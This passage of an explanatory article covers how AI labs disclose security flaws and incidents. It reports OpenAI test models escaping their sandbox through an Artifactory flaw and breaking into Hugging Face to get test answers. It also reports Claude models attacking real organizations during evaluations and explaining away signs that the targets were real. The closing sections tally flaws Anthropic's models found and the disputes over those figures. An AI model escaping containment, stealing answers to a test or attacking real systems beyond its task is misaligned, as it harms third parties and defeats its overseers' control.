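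Governments have mostly required companies to report on themselves. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A California law passed in 2025, SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither requirement covers what an outside researcher should do after finding a flaw.

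### When the laboratory is the intruder

In July 2026 two laboratories had to disclose break-ins by their own models.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with the models' usual refusals reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the test machines could reach only an internal service that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service's software, Artifactory, and used it to get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, as TechCentral.ie reports, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible.

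OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw to the vendor, as it would any other software flaw. For the models' behaviour, there was no vendor to notify and no patch to apply. The company deactivated the unreleased model involved, tightened its controls and brought in outside reviewers. In a later technical report, it admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios also reports that Meta disclosed a break-in by its models during testing.

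OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it on.

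In the case Anthropic judged most serious in its July assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

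Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, told the organizations it could reach on 27 July and published on 30 July. Neither of the two organizations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. Waiting 90 days would have made no sense because the affected organizations needed to know at once that someone had their data. But the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so although Anthropic disclosed it quickly after discovery, it had taken months to discover.

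Publishing quickly also led to a mistake. The July account attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test setup, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that the targets were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

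Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A software flaw is easier to describe correctly in a first report because other people can reproduce it. In this case, outsiders at first had only Anthropic's interpretation, although it later released the Mythos 5 transcript.

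### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic also discloses flaws that its models find in other people's software, and it keeps a public count of them. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for open-source projects:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
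| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted the entries in the accompanying ledger, which first lists each flaw as a cryptographic fingerprint and adds details later. Poireault reports that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. The rest were 217 flaws marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers and 193 not yet reported.

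Garrity and Anthropic give nearly the same number of flaws reported to maintainers, 5,083 and 5,087, but they disagree about how many have been fixed. By November, the ledger marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic's summary gave 629. The ledger figure is probably too low. In an earlier count, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 marked fixed in the ledger when the summary gave 421. The summary figure then rose by 208 and the ledger figure by only 15, which suggests that the ledger is updated well after flaws are fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also lists 442 CVE numbers that Garrity credits to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) doesn't explain why the ledger and summary differ.

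Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly patch in their own products. Even so, by Anthropic's own count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. The figure covers only findings that the security firms reviewed, so it doesn't measure the reliability of the unreviewed reports, which now outnumber the reviewed ones. It also includes known bugs and ones that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg had rejected more than half of the curl reports he reviewed and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

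Claude and maintainers also disagree about severity. Of the findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Outside specialists mostly agreed with Claude's ratings earlier in the year, but they didn't maintain the programs they were judging. Maintainers may know better which parts of a program an attacker can reach.

Checking reports has become the bottleneck. By early October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Others may find the same flaws during the delay, and Garrity's September count included 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic responded by offering maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves. Maintainers get reports sooner,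 but they take on the checking that the finder of a flaw has traditionally done.
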